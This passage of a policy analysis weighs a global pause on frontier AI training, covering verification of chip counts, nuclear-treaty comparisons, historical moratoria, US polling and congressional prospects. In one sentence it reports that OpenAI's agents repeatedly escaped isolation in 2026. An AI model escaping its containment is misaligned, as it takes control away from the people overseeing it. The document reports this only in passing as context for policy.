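Plan A estimates that governments would find 98.5% of the 20.2 million existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 hidden. If those were all as fast as H100s and worked together at 40% of their top speed, they could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about a day. Scher and colleagues argue more generally that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The 98.5% estimate may also be optimistic, because the computing power already smuggled into China is more than twice what Plan A expects to remain hidden. However,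 a Chinese government that joined the agreement could make the owners declare it.

Plan A doesn't rely on stopping every hidden run. It calculates that a secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the open projects would have far more computing power. That calculation depends on how much the secret project could learn from everyone else. In the plan's preferred version, almost all AI research would be public. *AI 2040 transparency plan* roughly estimates that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to outsiders, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed sites. The plan accepts the leaks because it treats bad regulation as a bigger worry than secret projects, and because it aims to limit the discovery of new algorithms in the first place. Someone more worried about cheating would probably choose the sealed sites.

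Stolen weights would help a secret project even more. The plan would limit the data leaving a research site to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a thief could copy out a model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, in about 12 days. Astral Codex Ten says the theft would take decades, but that would require a model hundreds of times larger or a much tighter limit. The plan would also publish everything that left the site, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as something else.

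Phones and laptops would be exempt at first. By one estimate, training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the consumer devices in the world, which nobody could organise in secret. But if efficiency kept improving threefold a year, about 1% would be enough after two years. The exemption is therefore safe only while the controls on research are effective.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

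People who design AI treaties often borrow from nuclear ones. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adapted a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have a great advantage over anyone verifying a limit on AI training, because they look for a material with fixed physical properties. They can weigh uranium, measure how enriched it is, and wipe surfaces for particles that reveal undeclared enrichment. For planning purposes, the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as enough for a bomb. Those amounts stay the same, while the computation needed to train a model of a given ability may fall by two-thirds every year. A chip also carries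 no trace of past work once someone has erased the records, and a thief can copy a finished model without removing anything an inspector could count.

Inspectors of AI training would have some advantages that nuclear inspectors lack. With good records, they can rerun a computation to check a country's account of it, which is impossible with a year of uranium enrichment. A data centre can stop work within seconds, whereas uranium remains dangerous after the machines that enriched it stop. There are also fewer factories making advanced chips than mines producing uranium.

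Nuclear inspectors have had the same trouble with undeclared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material while the government ran a secret weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency later gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them, including access to places those countries hadn't declared as nuclear sites.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a poor model for the most important part of an AI agreement, which is inspecting the United States and China. Those two countries would have to accept the most inspections under a worldwide AI limit, but the treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, not in the five states it recognises as having them, which include both. American and Soviet arms control is a closer precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile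 factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah, so that each side could check what left the other's factory.

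## Would a pause win support, hold and end on time?

The first halt in nuclear testing began in 1958, about thirty years before inspectors moved in at Votkinsk. It had no inspectors and lasted less than three years. People on both sides of the AI debate often cite it, along with three cases from biology in which scientists or governments tried to stop work they considered dangerous.

### Four earlier halts

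In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that join DNA from different sources. They worried most about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and about putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria related to those in the human gut. Several of them worked in the field, so the request applied to them too. Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed the halt. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

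The historian Susan Wright is less admiring in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She describes how the organisers limited the discussion to laboratory accidents, leaving out biological weapons, and how governments relaxed the rules within a few years as industry took an interest. The guidelines bound only laboratories with NIH funding, so companies followed them voluntarily.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, as talks on a test ban opened in Geneva. No treaty bound them. American scientists continued secret experiments at Los Alamos with nuclear yields so small that their government didn't count them as tests. France, which had not promised to refrain from testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and two months later it set off the largest bomb in history. The United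 States also resumed testing, and in 1962 there were 178 nuclear explosions, the most in any year. This surge was a kind of catch-up, because weapons designers had kept working during the halt.

In a broadcast on 2 March 1962, President Kennedy said the United States had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He added that a free society can't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that may never take place. The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which governments could detect from abroad. It allowed underground tests, largely because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections they needed to tell a small underground test from an earthquake, and testing moved underground. A limit on large training runs could similarly lead developers to put more effort into research that inspectors can't see.

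In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier for mammals to catch through the air. It asked other researchers to pause voluntarily. The halt was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which it did in December 2017, 38 months later. Under that policy, federal officials had to review the riskiest proposals before funding them. But in 2023 the US Government Accountability Office found that the policy didn't specify how likely a dangerous result had to be before a proposal needed review.

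The worst dispute about this halt is over what it covered. In 2016 NIH officials decided that it did not cover a project on bat coronaviruses involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and critics still say they were wrong. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research again, so the new policy evidently hadn't settled the matter.

In the fourth case, a proposed halt never formally began. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, although an international summit had called such attempts irresponsible three years earlier. *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, 2019), which Berg also signed, called on countries to ban the practice for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could allow it if it gave public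 notice and had broad agreement at home.

Governments did not adopt a worldwide moratorium on heritable genome editing. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and a World Health Organization committee drew up recommendations. Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions. Many of those rules were older than the call for a moratorium, so the call can't be given much credit for them.

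### What frontier AI shares with the four cases

| Case | Who had to stop | Commercial stakes | Detecting a breach | Agreed end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Many laboratories in a small field | Small at first | Hard, until someone published | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them |
| Nuclear tests | Three governments | Small | Easy in the atmosphere, hard underground | None |
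| Virus research | Scientists who wanted US funding | Small | Easy for the funder, hard elsewhere | A new federal policy |
| Heritable gene editing | Any capable clinic | Small but growing | Hard before a birth | About five years, then national choice |
| Frontier AI | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Very large | Easy for the largest runs, hard for research | Disputed |

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear testing because both have few participants, including rival great powers, and outsiders can see the largest activities but not the small ones. That resemblance isn't encouraging, since the nuclear halt is the one that collapsed. But that halt had no inspection system, and most serious proposals for a worldwide AI limit include one.

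None of the other cases involved comparable commercial stakes. Genentech, the first big company built on recombinant DNA, was founded in April 1976, two months before the NIH guidelines came out. The scientists who stopped their experiments in 1974 put their publications at risk, but they didn't have investors waiting for the next product, as OpenAI, Anthropic and the companies that build their data centres do.

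Biologists in 1975 could also partly solve their problem by working behind physical barriers and using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. AI developers isolate their models too, but OpenAI's agents repeatedly got out of isolation in 2026.

The virus case is the strongest reason to doubt that an AI pause would end on time. That pause was to end when an existing government adopted a new policy, which took 38 months. The Sanders–Casar bill sets a much harder condition for ending its pause, a fully staffed department. A similar delay would be more dangerous for AI because the catch-up jump grows with the length of the pause. If chips and methods kept improving at their recent rate, the jump could be 15-fold after one year and about 5,000-fold after 38 months.

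The four cases don't give a reliable success rate. People remember them because they were dramatic or because scientists are proud of them, while appeals that nobody followed tend to be forgotten. Any count that includes the 2019 call on gene editing should also include the 2023 letter on AI. The rate also depends on what counts as success, since the virus halt lasted until its end condition was met but produced a policy that few people admire. Even if the four were a random sample and three had succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%.

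### What the public wants depends on the options

A pause imposed by law would also need voters to keep supporting it. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% of Americans hold this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% think development is too slow. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel for the survey in late September.

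Someone can think AI is developing too fast without wanting the government to stop it. Several polls have asked about specific policies. Independent ones include Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, published its own results in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), by Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, cites a survey by the polling company Ipsos.

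| Who asked | Sample | Policy in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, a survey company | 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | A "temporary pause" on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute, a campaigner | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% for |
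| The same campaigner | The same adults | "Slow, heavily regulated" development | 73% for |
| Ipsos, cited by Public Citizen | Americans, March 2026 | AI development needs to slow down | 66% agree |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | Stop, slow down, keep the present pace or speed up | 30%, 47%, 14% and 5% |

About two-thirds of people support a pause when a poll asks only about a pause. When Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". The surveys differ in other ways, but the number of options probably explains much of the gap. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% supported an immediate pause and 73% supported slow development, so at least 37% must have supported both. Many people apparently treat "pause" and "slow down" as two ways of asking for more caution.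 CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another independent poll from September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The campaigner's figure for a pause is close to Verasight's, so there is little sign that the sponsor distorted the result. The wording probably matters more, since Verasight told people that "some experts" had proposed a pause but didn't mention any experts who opposed it or anything the respondents might lose. Many voters already wanted caution before the 2026 incidents. Public Citizen's memo also cites a 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down.

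Support for a ban on superintelligence is harder to measure. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported support for a bill that combines a pause, a permanent ban and a new department, but a single answer doesn't show which of these voters liked. A ban may be easier to support than a pause because it prohibits something nobody has yet. Many people also doubt that a ban would work. In Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), a majority expected someone to build superhuman AI anyway.

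Mentioning China doesn't turn most voters against regulation. In a Fox News poll of registered voters in December 2025, about eight in ten preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, by Swartz, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Swartz works for Change Research, a polling company with many Democratic clients.

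Americans care about competing with China, though how many depends on the question. In the AP-NORC survey, slightly fewer than half considered it highly important, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac used a looser standard, and 69% said competing with China was important. In the same poll, 81% put safety ahead of leading in innovation, according to elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

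These questions are about rules and caution. A voter who accepts stricter rules at some risk to the American lead might still oppose a pause if Chinese companies kept training. Opponents of a pause would publicize that possibility. Support could also fade if people blamed the pause for lost jobs or falling stock prices. Whoever ran the pause would start with little public trust, since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 39% of AP-NORC's trusted neither party to handle AI well.

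### AI researchers are more divided

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. The question was about AI progress in general, so the answers don't show how many would support a law to slow it.

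In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, with a question that came closer to the idea of a pause. About 70% opposed halting research aimed at human-level general AI until there was a way to fully control such systems. The public gave nearly the opposite answer to the Future of Life Institute, though full control is a very demanding standard. Researchers know more about the technology than the public does, but a halt would also stop their own work. Both surveys came before the July 2026 breach, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies have since asked for the means to slow down.

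### Congress after the midterms

The politics of AI changed on 3 November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This concern isn't a mandate for a pause. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the many local ballot measures against data centres were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

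Of the main federal proposals, only the Sanders–Casar bill would stop frontier training outright. It is still in committee in both houses and will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the new Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Some members of that Congress support a pause. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence the day after the election. The newly elected William Lawrence of Michigan had campaigned for a pause.

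Even a united Democratic party couldn't pass the bill alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump then vetoed the bill, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him, assuming everyone voted. Sanders still hopes to win over Trump, who he says "changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Unless Trump does change his mind, the bill is very unlikely to become law before his term ends in January 2029.

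Narrower bills have better prospects. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It addresses risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). None of these would directly slow training, but auditors would help anyone who later wanted to enforce a limit. Trump endorsed voluntary audits in the White House Accord, so he may be more willing to sign an auditing law than one that lets officials block models, as the three competing frontier bills in Congress would.

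Democrats also have to organise themselves. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported that they plan to introduce many AI bills. Those bills will compete for time. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker of the House, hasn't ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

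Lau and colleagues expect state legislatures to move faster than Congress, and Democrats will hold 30 governorships. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties for developers. In November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would preserve stricter state laws. A state could try to limit training inside its borders, but a company could move the work to a data centre in another state. The Justice Department also already has a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
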